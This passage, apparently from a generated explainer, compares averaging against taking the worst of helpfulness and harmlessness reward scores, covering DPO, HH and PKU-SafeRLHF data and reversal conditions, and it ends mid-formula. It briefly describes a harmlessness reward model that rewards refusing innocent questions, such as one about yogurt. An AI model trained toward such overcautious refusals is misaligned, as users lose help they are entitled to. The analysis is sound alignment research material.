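# Combining helpfulness and harmlessness rewards: the average score and the worst-objective score

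## Why are helpfulness and harmlessness scored separately, and how do the scores conflict?

Developers of language models usually want answers to be both helpful and harmless. A helpful answer does what the user asked, accurately and in enough detail. A harmless answer does not assist a crime, expose private data, insult anyone or do other damage. Developers often measure each quality with a *reward model*, which gives any new answer a numerical score. They train this model on comparisons that people or other AI systems have made between answers. Researchers call a quality with its own score an *objective*.

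Someone who wants to train a model on helpfulness and harmlessness scores, or to use them to decide which of two models is better, has to combine them. The *average score* is the equally weighted mean of the two, and the *worst-objective score* is the lower of the two. Averaging lets a gain on one objective hide a loss on the other. Taking the lower score exposes the loss but introduces other errors. The choice matters because the two scores mostly do not rise and fall together in dialogue.

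### From a comparison to a trained model

People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, so the raw material is comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ with two answers and picks one. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings, assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the difference in scores fixes the odds of the choice:

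$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, add an output that returns a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))]$. This formula depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

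The model that developers then train on the scores is the *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ because it amounts to a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Training starts from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy tends to learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

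Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the expression above has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference and leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

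$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

With two objectives, $r$ must combine a helpfulness reward $r_H$ and a harmlessness reward $r_S$. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, write the usual combination as a weighted sum, $\omega_H r_H + \omega_S r_S$. The counterpart in DPO is to mix helpfulness comparisons with harmlessness comparisons. The weakness of this mixture, they point out, is that no comparison in it is labeled for both objectives.

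### Why two sets of labels

Bradley-Terry doesn't require separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators could just choose the better answer overall, but that choice wouldn't show why they made it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between medical answers with their ratings of the same answers. The preferred answer rated no higher on harmlessness in 46.0% of 5,162 votes. Most of those votes were ties, as it rated strictly lower in only 4.0%. In that setting, overall preference seldom contradicts safety but carries little information about it.

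Anthropic's 2022 data set, HH (helpful and harmless), set the pattern for collecting helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and selected the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness part, they tried to draw out harmful replies and selected the more harmful one, so their choices have to be reversed to score harmlessness. The two parts hold about 160,000 comparisons, each labeled for only one of the two objectives. This can mislead readers who forget which objective a label refers to. For example, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reproduces an HH pair in which the answer marked worse is a refusal to give out a senator's home address. That label means the refusal was less helpful and doesn't indicate whether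 it was safer.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested whether a single reward model could learn both parts of HH. They trained 54 small reward models, some on the helpfulness part, some on the harmlessness part and some on both. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the mixed model also got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests.

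The first of these figures looks worse than it is, since the mixed model's accuracy on the helpfulness tests stays within eight points of the helpfulness-only model's. The mixed model mostly loses what the harmlessness data taught. On one set of deliberately deceptive answer pairs, for instance, the harmlessness-only model was right 74% of the time, the helpfulness-only model 23% and the mixed model 21%. On these tests, the helpfulness objective mostly displaced the harmlessness objective, which is a fair reason to keep the scores separate, at least for models of this size (the largest belong to the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families).

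HH is still widely used, with over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, according to Tanwar and Atanasova. But much recent work on the two objectives uses PKU-SafeRLHF, which puts both labels on the same pair. According to *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), the dataset has about 90,000 prompts with two answers each, and annotators recorded which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and how severe any safety violation is on a scale from 0 to 3. "Safer" only means safer than the other answer. The *Curriculum Learning* study ran 43,452 of these pairs through a GPT-4o-mini safety filter, which classed the preferred answer as unsafe in 82.2% of them. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn which of two bad answers is less bad without learning a clear line between bad and acceptable answers.

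### Conflicting pairs and the Pareto front

Two answers to one prompt form a *conflicting pair* when the two reward models rank them in opposite order. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the helpfulness difference $r_H(x,y_0) - r_H(x,y_1)$ and the harmlessness difference $r_S(x,y_0) - r_S(x,y_1)$ having opposite signs. The paper includes three scored answers to a user who wants to make a phishing website better at collecting personal data. All three decline, so the answer in the table below that fulfils the request is invented as an example. Its scores follow the pattern of another request in the paper, where a model supplied a purported home address and received 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness.

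| Answer to the phishing request | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions (invented scores) | 13.00 | −30.00 |
| Refusal, with an offer to help build a legitimate site | 11.81 | 12.31 |
| Refusal, with a warning about the law | −5.06 | 18.50 |
| Refusal, with a closing "anything else?" | −10.50 | 11.44 |

The last answer is worse on both objectives than either the refusal with a warning or the safe alternative. Those two answers therefore *Pareto-dominate* it, meaning that they do at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes that nothing dominates, where no objective can improve without loss on another. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) sets out this standard vocabulary for policies. Three of the answers here are on the front. Any two of them conflict, because with two objectives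 and no ties, two undominated answers must differ in opposite directions.

The safe alternative scores higher on both objectives than a policy that randomly complies half the time and refuses with a warning half the time, which averages 3.97 for helpfulness and −5.75 for harmlessness. Moving from the refusal to the safe alternative gains 16.87 points of helpfulness and loses 6.19 of harmlessness. Moving from the safe alternative to full instructions gains only 1.19 points of helpfulness and loses 42.31 of harmlessness. If the invented helpfulness score for full instructions had been 11 rather than 13, they would have dropped off the front. A small difference in one reward model's score can therefore change whether compliance counts as a trade-off or simply a mistake.

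### How often the scores conflict

Lee and colleagues measured the conflict in an appendix to their paper on MAESTRO, a method for training one policy that users can steer between objectives. They generated answers with a model trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reward training, scored each answer with two reward models, and counted how often the two scores ranked a pair of answers in the same order. Unrelated scores would give the same order half the time. The rank correlation in the last column runs from −1, for reversed orders, to 1, for identical orders.

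| Prompts | Objectives | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (dialogue) | Harmless, helpful | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails (dialogue) | Harmless, helpful | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails (dialogue) | Humorous, helpful | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH (dialogue) | Humorous, helpful | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit posts (summaries) | Good summary, faithful | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit posts (summaries), other summary scorer | Good summary, faithful | 43.8% | −0.185 |

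On dialogue, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores disagree on roughly three in four response pairs, far more than chance, so raising one score will usually lower the other. On summaries, they disagree only slightly, so there is little trade-off between them. With the alternative summary scorer, the steerable policy gave nearly identical responses whatever weights it received.

Some of the conflict measured in dialogue may be an artefact of the scorers. The same two reward models, built on GPT-2, scored both dialogue sets, so 26.0% and 26.1% are not independent readings. Lee and colleagues also found that the harmlessness model rewards refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, where a different harmlessness model penalises them. That fault cannot explain all of the disagreement, because they report that it does not arise on BeaverTails, whose prompts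 really are harmful, and the disagreement there is just as strong. They also count response pairs without specifying that both responses answer the same prompt, so 74% is not strictly a rate of conflicting pairs. Finally, counting only the signs of the score differences treats trivial differences like large ones. For example, Vu and colleagues show two refusals with the same ending whose scores differ by 0.25 on helpfulness and by 2.69 in the other direction on harmlessness.

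Human labels show a much lower rate of conflict. *Conformal Arbitrage* kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs whose answers differ in severity and whose more helpful answer is not the safer one. This left 3,552 pairs, about 4% of the corpus. That is an undercount, because the severity condition excludes many pairs. Still, the gap between 4% and 74% is a reason not to quote any single rate of conflict, since the rate depends on who judges and which answers they judge.

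### Is the prompt the limit?

Huang and colleagues attribute the conflict to the prompts. They claim that a prompt with a single intent, such as a plainly harmful request, limits which combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness scores any answer can reach. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers per prompt from one model. On pure safety prompts, over 30% of answers received the lowest helpfulness grade, and sampling more answers did not improve this. On pure helpfulness prompts, the share of answers with the top two grades changed by less than two percentage points. They then trained on the best and worst of the sampled answers. Training on both objectives at once gave a harmless rate above 99%, but the helpfulness win rate stayed at 53 to 54% for every sample size.

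The plateau is real, but it does not establish the claim. If the reported shares cover all sampled answers, as the wording suggests, they should stay constant as more answers are drawn from the same distribution. The score of the best answer found should rise. On the phishing example, a single-intent harmful prompt, one policy produced an answer that scored high on both objectives. The limit may therefore come as much from what the sampled model tends to write as from the prompt.

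Their remedy, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), rewrites the prompts. It selects prompts whose answers score low on the neglected objective and uses a language model to combine each with a query of complementary intent. It keeps the rewritten prompts that produce both acceptable and unacceptable answers, then trains with DPO on the best acceptable answer against the worst unacceptable one. The trained model reached a harmless rate of 96.54% and a helpfulness win rate of 79.13%, compared with about 95% and 70% for the strongest baselines. (The mean of MORA's two figures is 87.8%, but the paper reports 86.67%.) The harmless rate comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the win rate from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, so the evaluation does not test the original claim that one answer can satisfy both objectives.

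An opposing practice leaves the prompts unchanged and filters the training pairs. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a pair reward-consistent if the winner scores higher than the loser on every objective. In HelpSteer2, a widely used helpfulness data set, 60% of pairs fail this test. (The preprint, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, gives 40%, counting only pairs whose winner does not beat the loser on harmlessness.) The argument for filtering is that the objectives' gradients, the directions in which training moves the policy, conflict on inconsistent pairs. A DPO step on one pair can only raise the winner relative to the loser or do the reverse, so two objectives push the policy the same way only when they favor the same response.

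To test this, they took a model already trained for harmlessness and trained it further for helpfulness on different parts of one data set:

| Further training on | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

Training on consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but achieved only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain, perhaps because so few pairs remained. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled eight new answers per prompt and built consistent pairs from them. When they trained on both objectives at once, this method scored 96.34% on harmlessness and 77.01% on helpfulness. Their baseline figures are identical to those in the MORA paper, which does not include their method in its comparison. Rewriting the prompts scored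 0.2 points higher on harmlessness and about two points higher on helpfulness than filtering new answers to the original prompts, which is weak evidence that the prompts were the obstacle.

Filtering is also disputed. *GD²PO* (2026) extends it to reinforcement learning by dropping answers on which the rewards conflict. *GPDPO* (2026) reports better results from learning on such conflicts, with accuracy up from 62.48% to 64.99% on a small model, though this is task accuracy, not safety. Vu and colleagues found that excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine of their settings. Xu and colleagues themselves suggest mixing 5 to 10% of inconsistent pairs back in. On the phishing request, a strict filter deletes the comparison between the refusal with a warning and the safe alternative, which is the one most worth learning from. But to keep that pair, a developer has to declare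 one of the two answers the winner, and the two scores, taken separately, don't determine which.

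## What do the two scores measure, and when do they rank models differently?

To choose between two responses or two models when one is more helpful and the other more harmless, a developer needs a rule that combines the two scores into one. The simplest rules are the average score and the worst-objective score. They often lead to the same choice, and a short calculation shows exactly when they differ.

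### The average, the worst and the gap

Let $H$ be the helpfulness score and $S$ the harmlessness score. These can belong to a single answer, or they can be a policy's mean scores over many prompts. (Taking the lower score for each answer first and averaging over prompts afterwards can give a different result.) The average score $A$, the worst-objective score $W$ and the gap $G$ are

$$A = \frac{H+S}{2}, \qquad W = \min(H,S), \qquad G = |H-S|.$$

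If helpfulness is the lower score, it lies $(S-H)/2$ below the average, which is half the gap. If harmlessness is lower, it lies $(H-S)/2$ below the average, again half the gap. In both cases

$$W = A - \frac{G}{2},$$

and the higher of the two scores is $A + G/2$. In the phishing example, the refusal with a warning scored −5.06 for helpfulness and 18.50 for harmlessness. Its average is 6.72 and its gap is 23.56. Subtracting half the gap from the average gives −5.06 again.

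The worst-objective score equals the average minus half the gap between the two objectives. If a policy gains one point on both objectives, both measures rise by one point. If it gains a point on only one objective, the average rises by half a point, whichever objective it is. The worst-objective score doesn't change if the gain is on the stronger objective, but it rises by a full point if the gain is on the weaker one, until that objective catches up.

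### When the rankings differ

Suppose that policy P has a higher average than policy Q. Subtracting the identity for Q from the identity for P gives

$$W_P - W_Q = (A_P - A_Q) - \tfrac{1}{2}(G_P - G_Q).$$

Q has the higher worst-objective score when the right-hand side is negative. So P leads on the average and Q leads on the worst objective exactly when

$$0 < A_P - A_Q < \tfrac{1}{2}(G_P - G_Q).$$

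A *reversal* occurs when model P has the higher average score but model Q has the higher worst-objective score. If a model's gap is the difference between its helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, a reversal requires P's lead in average to be less than half the amount by which P's gap exceeds Q's. For instance, if P's gap is 4 points wider than Q's, P needs a lead of more than 2 points in average to stay ahead on the worst objective too. If P's gap is no wider than Q's, a reversal is impossible.

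When the same objective is the weaker one for both policies, the average favors P and the worst-objective score favors Q if P scores lower than Q on that objective but gains more than it loses on the stronger one. For example, a loss of 2 points and a gain of 3 raise the average by half a point and lower the worst-objective score by 2. If the gain is only 1 point, both scores rank Q higher, but the average falls by only half a point, which understates the 2-point loss on the weaker objective.

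A reversal also requires the two reward models to disagree about P and Q. If P scores at least as high as Q on both objectives, neither its average nor its lower score can fall below Q's. But disagreement alone is not enough. The reward models disagree about every pair among three of the four answers to the phishing request, yet both measures put all four in the same order. The safe alternative comes first (average 12.06, lower score 11.81), followed by the refusal with a warning (6.72 and −5.06), the refusal with a closing question (0.47 and −10.50) and full instructions (−8.50 and −30.00).

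### More than two objectives

With $K$ objectives and scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, half the gap gives way to the distance between the average and the lowest score:

$$D = A - W = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - W).$$

The same subtraction as before shows that P leads on the average and Q on the worst objective exactly when

$$0 < A_P - A_Q < D_P - D_Q.$$

For two objectives, $D$ is $G/2$, so the condition reduces to the earlier one. For more than two, the difference between the best and worst scores no longer determines $D$. For example, that difference is 10 both for scores of 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10 and for scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, but the first set has an average of 8 and a $D$ of 8, while the second has an average of 2 and a $D$ of 2.

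As the number of objectives grows, smaller gains on the others are enough to offset a loss on one in the average. With five objectives, a policy that loses 4 points on its weakest can still raise its average if it gains slightly more than 1 point on each of the other four. Lee and colleagues prove a lemma about this kind of trade, with different users' preference weights in place of objectives. In their example, one policy scores $\Delta$ higher than a second under most weightings, but $\Delta$ lower under a group of weightings with total probability $\varepsilon$, where the second policy is already at its weakest. The first policy's expected score is $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$ higher than the second's, and its minimum is $\Delta$ lower. For $K$ equally weighted objectives, $\varepsilon$ is $1/K$, so losing $\Delta$ on the weakest objective and gaining $\Delta$ on each of the others leaves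 the average unchanged for two objectives and raises it by $0.6\Delta$ for five.

### An experiment that reports both scores

Vu and colleagues report both scores for 36 trained policies in a study of *active preference learning*, which is meant to select the comparisons most worth labeling. Labeling every pair of answers for every objective is expensive, and many of the labels would barely improve the policy. They tested four selection methods on three models and three data sets.

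The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. PKU-SafeRLHF supplied two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback supplied four: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. HelpSteer supplied five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Each run lasted six rounds. In each round, the current policy generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs of answers. The selection method then chose which 300 labels to collect, for a total of 1,800 over the run. Each label records which answer in a pair is better on one objective. DPO then trained the policy on that round's labels, using the same procedure in every run to combine the objectives' gradients.

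The simplest method, Random, chooses each combination of pair and objective at random. APO and ActiveDPO come from work on a single objective. APO, from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), represents each answer as a vector of features and picks the prompt and pair with the greatest uncertainty, meaning the pair whose difference in features is least covered by earlier labels. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's gradients instead of separate features, so the choice of labels depends on the model being trained. In the paper's tests with a single reward, ActiveDPO produced higher-scoring answers than random selection or APO.

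OGC-DPO (objective-conditioned gradient coverage), the method that Vu and colleagues propose, scores every combination of a pair $z$ and an objective $k$:

$$u_k(z) = |q(z) - p_k(z)| \cdot \|\phi(z)\|_{V_k^{-1}}.$$

Here $q$ is the policy's implicit probability that the first answer is better, and $p_k$ is the probability that objective $k$ favors it, as estimated by a small add-on model for that objective. The difference $q - p_k$ comes from the DPO loss. If $Y$ is 1 when the first answer wins and 0 when it loses, the gradient is proportional to $q - Y$, and averaging $q - Y$ over the estimated label probabilities gives $q - p_k$. The score is therefore near zero when the expected label matches the policy's existing preference.

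The other factor measures novelty. The vector $\phi$ is the direction in which training on the pair would push the policy, compressed and scaled to a standard length. The matrix $V_k$ records the directions that earlier labels for objective $k$ have covered, and the norm is large when $\phi$ is not among them. OGC-DPO takes the combination with the highest score, updates $V_k$ for that objective alone and repeats until it has used up the round's budget. In the first round, it chooses what to label at random because the add-on models are untrained until then.

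Every method gets 300 labels a round, but some can spread them over more pairs. ActiveDPO and APO label each chosen pair for every objective, so they cover 150 pairs a round with two objectives and only 60 with five. Random and OGC-DPO can cover as many as 300 pairs, which may account for part of their advantage.

### The oracle reward models

Existing reward models, called oracles here, supplied the labels instead of people. For PKU-SafeRLHF, these were the two models from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which were trained on separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. The helpfulness model learned only from comparisons. The harm model, or cost model, also learned from labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, so that a cost of zero separates the two. Vu and colleagues flip the sign of the cost so that higher means safer. For example, the model's public documentation,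 PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, lists a cost of −10.75 for a friendly greeting, which becomes a harmlessness score of 10.75.

For UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the oracle was ArmoRM, a single reward model with a separate output for each objective. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained those outputs to predict numerical ratings instead of comparisons (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*).

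An oracle draws each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so it sometimes chooses the answer with the lower score. After training, the same reward models score the policy's answers to held-out prompts, which gives the average and worst-objective scores. The third measure is the win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, chose the trained policy's answer over the answer from the policy before training.

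### A reversal on PKU-SafeRLHF

The table gives the results on PKU-SafeRLHF. The gap is $2(A-W)$, calculated from the two published scores.

| Model | Labels chosen by | Average | Worst objective | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Random | 9.37 | 5.43 | 7.88 | 65.9% |
| | ActiveDPO | 8.56 | 1.58 | 13.96 | 41.1% |
| | APO | 8.61 | 1.96 | 13.30 | 55.4% |
| | OGC-DPO | 10.72 | 6.74 | 7.96 | 70.0% |
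| Llama-3.2-3B | Random | 8.27 | 3.79 | 8.96 | 66.5% |
| | ActiveDPO | 5.46 | 1.34 | 8.24 | 53.7% |
| | APO | 7.87 | 5.30 | 5.14 | 61.0% |
| | OGC-DPO | 8.71 | 7.66 | 2.10 | 76.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Random | 9.42 | 8.54 | 1.76 | 58.7% |
| | ActiveDPO | 9.31 | 8.42 | 1.78 | 57.6% |
| | APO | 8.98 | 7.64 | 2.68 | 53.9% |
| | OGC-DPO | 9.66 | 9.13 | 1.06 | 59.3% |

OGC-DPO comes first on all three measures for every model, but for Llama the choice of score changes which method comes second. Random selection has the higher average, 8.27 against 7.87 for APO, while APO has the higher worst-objective score, 5.30 against 3.79. Random leads by 0.40 on the average, but the gap between its helpfulness and harmlessness scores is 3.82 points wider than APO's. Half of that difference is 1.91, which is larger than the lead and so meets the condition for a reversal. Subtracting 1.91 from 0.40 gives −1.51,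 the difference between the two worst-objective scores.

If the same objective is the weaker one for both policies, moving from APO to Random loses 1.51 points on that objective and gains 2.31 on the other. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the developer wants.

The reversal is larger than the measurement noise that Vu and colleagues report. Across three evaluation seeds, the standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.06 for the two average scores, and 0.06 and 0.23 for the two worst-objective scores. Those seeds vary only the evaluation, so they don't show how much the scores would change between training runs.

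The GPT-4o win rates agree with the average here, at 66.5% for Random and 61.0% for APO. The three models give 18 pairs of policies within the same model on PKU-SafeRLHF. The order of the averages matches the win rates in all 18 pairs, and the order of the worst-objective scores matches in 17. The one exception is this reversal, so these win rates favor the average over the worst-objective score because of a single pair. GPT-4o also compared each policy with its starting point, not Random's answers directly with APO's. The paper's table gives no margin of error for the win rates. With 100 prompts, the number that Lin and colleagues used in their own evaluation, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 5.5 percentage points.

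The win rate still matters because it is the only measure that does not come from the oracles. The oracles are reward models that both label the training pairs and score the finished policies, so a policy that learned their mistakes would score higher on both the average and the worst objective. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated measures may not match human preferences. The oracles and GPT-4o both rank OGC-DPO first, which is some reassurance, although neither ranking comes from human judges.

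### A hidden loss with Qwen

With Qwen, both scores rank Random above ActiveDPO, but the gap is much larger on the worst-objective score. Moving from Random to ActiveDPO lowers the worst-objective score by 3.85, from 5.43 to 1.58, but lowers the average by only 0.81, from 9.37 to 8.56. The average falls less because the other objective rises by an implied 2.23, from 13.31 to 15.54, which offsets more than half of the loss. If that gain had exceeded 3.85, ActiveDPO would have had the higher average, and the two scores would have ranked the policies in opposite order.

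The figure of 2.23 is based on the assumption that the same objective is the weaker one for both policies. We can't confirm this from the worst-objective score, which doesn't identify the objective. For ActiveDPO, the weaker objective is probably helpfulness. Vu and colleagues break down Qwen's results by objective and find that ActiveDPO and APO made the model more harmless and less helpful than it was before training. In the average, the gain in harmlessness concealed the loss of helpfulness, which is the reverse of the usual worry that extra helpfulness will conceal harm.

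GPT-4o preferred the ActiveDPO policy to the starting model only 41.1% of the time. ActiveDPO's average reward also stayed below the starting model's throughout training, as did APO's. But neither score fully explains the win rates. APO's win rate is 14 points higher than ActiveDPO's, although the two have similar average scores (8.61 and 8.56) and worst-objective scores (1.96 and 1.58).

### Why Gemma's rankings agree

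The gaps between the Gemma policies' helpfulness and harmlessness rewards are small, from 1.06 to 2.68 points. These gaps differ by at most 1.62 points, so the two scores could rank a pair of policies differently only if their averages were less than 0.81 points apart. The scores rank all the Gemma policies in the same order because each policy with a higher average also has a narrower gap.

This is the usual pattern on PKU-SafeRLHF. In 15 of the 18 pairs, the policy with the higher average has the narrower gap, which rules out a reversal. In two of the other three, the lead in average is too large for a reversal. For example, with Qwen, OGC-DPO's gap is 0.08 wider than Random's, but its average is 1.35 higher. Both gaps are almost 8 points, but they hardly affect the comparison because they are nearly equal.

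In the cases where the choice of score matters, the two policies differ a lot in gap and little in average. With Llama, Random and APO differ by 3.82 in gap and 0.40 in average. The policy with the wider gap has the higher average, so the two scores rank the policies in opposite orders. Random and ActiveDPO with Qwen differ by 6.08 in gap and 0.81 in average, but there the policy with the wider gap already has the lower average, so it trails by even more on the worst-objective score.

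### Nearly identical scores on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer

On the other two data sets, the selection methods barely differ. The table shows the average score, then the worst-objective score, for four of the six combinations of model and data set. Vu and colleagues multiply these scores by 100.

| Data set and model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen | 79.69 / 76.50 | 79.63 / 76.65 | 79.80 / 76.70 | 80.01 / 76.99 |
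| HelpSteer, Qwen | 69.46 / 52.98 | 69.41 / 52.88 | 69.45 / 53.10 | 69.55 / 53.03 |
| HelpSteer, Llama | 69.38 / 48.85 | 69.38 / 48.89 | 69.44 / 48.81 | 69.67 / 49.00 |
| HelpSteer, Gemma | 67.86 / 51.16 | 67.90 / 51.10 | 67.92 / 51.17 | 67.97 / 51.21 |

On UltraFeedback, the averages range from 77.97 to 78.70 for Llama and from 75.10 to 75.46 for Gemma. OGC-DPO has the highest average in all six combinations, but its worst-objective score is slightly below APO's on UltraFeedback with Llama and on HelpSteer with Qwen, so both cases are reversals. In the HelpSteer case, OGC-DPO's average is 0.10 higher than APO's, but its distance $D$ from average to worst is 0.17 larger, so the condition for several objectives holds.

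Six of the 24 pairs in this table are reversals, a much higher rate than the one in 18 on PKU-SafeRLHF. But these six mean less, because in each the gap between the two averages is smaller than the standard deviation of at least one of them, so another evaluation could easily change the order.

The HelpSteer results also show that a wide gap between the two scores doesn't by itself make them rank methods differently. The worst-objective scores are 16 to 21 points below the averages, but for any one model this gap changes by less than 0.2 between methods, so it nearly cancels out when the methods are compared. The weakest objective is probably complexity, which scores lowest in every HelpSteer answer printed in the paper's side-by-side comparisons.

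The differences are small partly because ArmoRM's outputs tend to be correlated. Wang and colleagues found that most of its objectives correlate strongly with verbosity, and they subtract a verbosity penalty before combining them. Vu and colleagues use the outputs without this penalty, so longer answers may raise several objectives at once. When all objectives rise by similar amounts, so do the average and the worst-objective score.

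The labels may be a bigger problem. ArmoRM's raw scores are mostly between 0 and 1, and according to the paper, the oracle puts these into the Bradley-Terry formula. A difference of 10 points in the table's units is then a raw difference of only 0.10, so the better answer is labeled as preferred just 52.5% of the time. Even an answer claiming that a banana is clothing, which scores −2 for honesty against 89 for a correct one, would be preferred about 29% of the time. When Wang and colleagues train on comparisons, they avoid this by multiplying their combined score by a factor that starts at 100. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the raw scores often differ by several points, so the labels are much more reliable.

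Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform alike on very noisy data, and in the table they do. The win rates are no clearer. On HelpSteer with Gemma, Random has the lowest average but the highest win rate (63.3%), while APO has the second-highest average and the lowest win rate (56.9%). These two data sets therefore provide little evidence about which score is better, and the useful comparisons come from PKU-SafeRLHF.

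### Training without the conflicting pairs

In further runs of OGC-DPO, Vu and colleagues removed every conflicting pair, meaning any pair on which at least two objectives disagreed, and filled the budget with other pairs. The average score fell most on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen and Llama. It fell less on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, but it did so in every case.

Without the filter, conflicting pairs made up 50 to 60% of the pairs OGC-DPO selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29 to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58 to 80% on HelpSteer. The HelpSteer figure partly reflects the number of objectives. If each objective's preference were an independent coin toss, then with two objectives 50% of pairs would conflict, with four 87.5% and with five about 94%. By that standard, the objectives on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer agree more often than chance, while those on PKU-SafeRLHF do not.

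Conflicting pairs keep coming up because of the scoring rule. Suppose the estimates give the first answer an 80% chance of winning on helpfulness and a 30% chance on harmlessness. The policy's probability $q$ must differ from at least one of these by 25 percentage points or more. So at least one label for the pair would always be expected to produce an update, unless earlier labels have already covered its direction. On a pair without conflict, the policy's probability can come to match the estimates for every objective, and the score then drops to zero.

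This argument shows that an update will occur, but not that it will be an improvement. Two nearly identical refusals can also form a conflicting pair, and Vu and colleagues describe such pairs as uninformative. Their filter removes these along with the useful ones, so the experiment measures the net effect of all conflicts, not whether each one is worth labeling.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) reports the opposite result for ordinary DPO. As the share of conflicts in a combined data set grew, training on all of it became much worse, but training on a filtered subset did not. The two findings may be compatible. The data-selection study put preferences about several qualities into one training set, where contradictory labels work against each other in a single loss. Vu and colleagues keep each objective's labels separate and combine the gradients with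 a method built for conflicts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they also label only 300 of the 6,000 available combinations in each round.

They report this test only in terms of the average score, but whether filtering helps can depend on which score is used. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with further helpfulness training, for example, the mean of the harmless rate and the helpfulness win rate is 67.2 for consistent pairs alone and 64.4 for all pairs. Filtering therefore raises the average by 2.7 points, but it lowers the worst-objective score by 13.2, from 56.53 to 43.35. The comparison depends on the assumption that a point of harmless rate on one test equals a point of win rate on another.

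## Does "worst" mean anything when the two reward models use different scales?

The average and the worst-objective score both count a point of helpfulness as equal to a point of harmlessness. To use the worst-objective score, a developer also has to assume that a 2 for helpfulness is as good as a 2 for harmlessness. Most reward models learn from comparisons between answers, which can't establish that the two scores are equally good.

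### The zero that comparisons leave open

Suppose one reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, and another gives it

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x),$$

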